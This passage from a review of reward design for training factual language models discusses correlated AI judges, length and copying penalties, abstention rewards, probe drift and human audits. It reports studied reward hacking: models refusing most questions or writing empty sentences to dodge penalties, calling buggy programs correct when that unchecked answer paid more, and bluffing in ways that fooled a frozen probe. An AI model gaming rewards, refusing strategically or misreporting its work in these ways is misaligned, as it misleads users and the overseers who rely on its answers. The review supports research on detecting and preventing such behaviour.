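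AI judges share mistakes, so a panel of them helps less than the same number of independent judges would. According to one estimate in the review, nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. None of the studies reviewed tested methods for combining correlated judges in reinforcement learning. A panel that includes a different kind of labeller, such as a document checker, might do better than one made up entirely of language models that rely on memory.

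### Penalties for length and copying

Length control has to match the reward, because precision rewards tend to shorten answers, while checklists and general preferences tend to lengthen them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factuality reward with a penalty for excessive length and a score from a preference model. The penalty should discourage padding, but adding one to a reward that already favours short answers would shorten them further.

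Penalising one fault can also produce another. Pham and colleagues tried two standard ways to limit copying in answers based on retrieved passages. A KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at the original level, but refusals rose from 6% to 15% and answers became shorter. A direct penalty cut the share of copied words from 39% to 12%, but the model then declined 65% of the questions. Two-thirds of its sentences were empty and needed no evidence, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The researchers' own method, which credits only supported sentences that the model wrote itself, avoided these shortcuts.

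### Rewards for abstaining

Rewarding "I don't know" removes the incentive to guess, but the payment has to suit the model. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering only if

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda<\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Ideally the model would apply this rule to each question. If it can't tell which answers it will get right, training may push it to treat all questions alike. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this with a small model that answered 70% of school mathematics problems correctly, which puts the limit at about 2.3. Trained with a penalty of about 9, the model said it didn't know the answer to nearly every problem. With a penalty of about 3, also above the limit, it kept answering, perhaps because its accuracy improved during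 training. For obscure biographical facts that a model gets right 20% of the time, the limit is 0.25, so one penalty can't suit every subject.

Claims that nobody can check create the opposite incentive. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward $b$ without any check, while answering "buggy" earned $r$ only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. When a program has a bug, reporting it earns more on average only if $pr>b$, where $p$ is now the chance that the model's input works. Across seven set-ups with models of under 4 billion parameters, most runs with $pr$ well below $b$ ended with the model calling almost every buggy program correct, and no run with $pr$ above $b$ did.

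A document checker that accepts every uncontradicted claim, such as the binary retrieval-augmented reward, rewards uncheckable claims in the same way. The comparison suggests rewarding them less than supported claims. But when honest bug reports earned three times the threshold, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A checker that is too hard on uncheckable claims might similarly teach a model to leave out true but obscure facts, although these experiments covered only logic, code and arithmetic.

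### Frozen labellers and human audits

RLFR's probes read a frozen copy of the original model so that training can't change the labeller. Bottman and Oblomkov found another problem when they fitted a probe before training and then applied it to models that had learned to bluff. The activations still separated true from false verdicts, but the scores had shifted, and with its original cut-off the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the cases in which the models were bluffing. A frozen copy avoids that shift, but the labeller's errors also stay fixed, so the model has as long as it needs to learn wording that the labeller overrates.

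Human audits can reveal this, but using them as part of the reward is expensive. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to get past most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers. They ran 500 steps of 256 answers each. At $4 an answer, human checks would cost $51,200 on every tenth step and $256,000 on every second step. Training would also have to pause for each round of checks.

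An audit costs much less if it only needs to detect that errors are increasing. Checking 100 answers at each of ten points in training would cost about $4,000. The sample should come from answers that the labeller accepted, since those contain the errors that training reinforces. If 20% of the accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 100 estimates the error rate to within about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise to 40%.

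Mahmoud and colleagues found a free warning sign that could help developers decide when to audit. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that peak, so a developer who relied on the reward would have stopped training too late.
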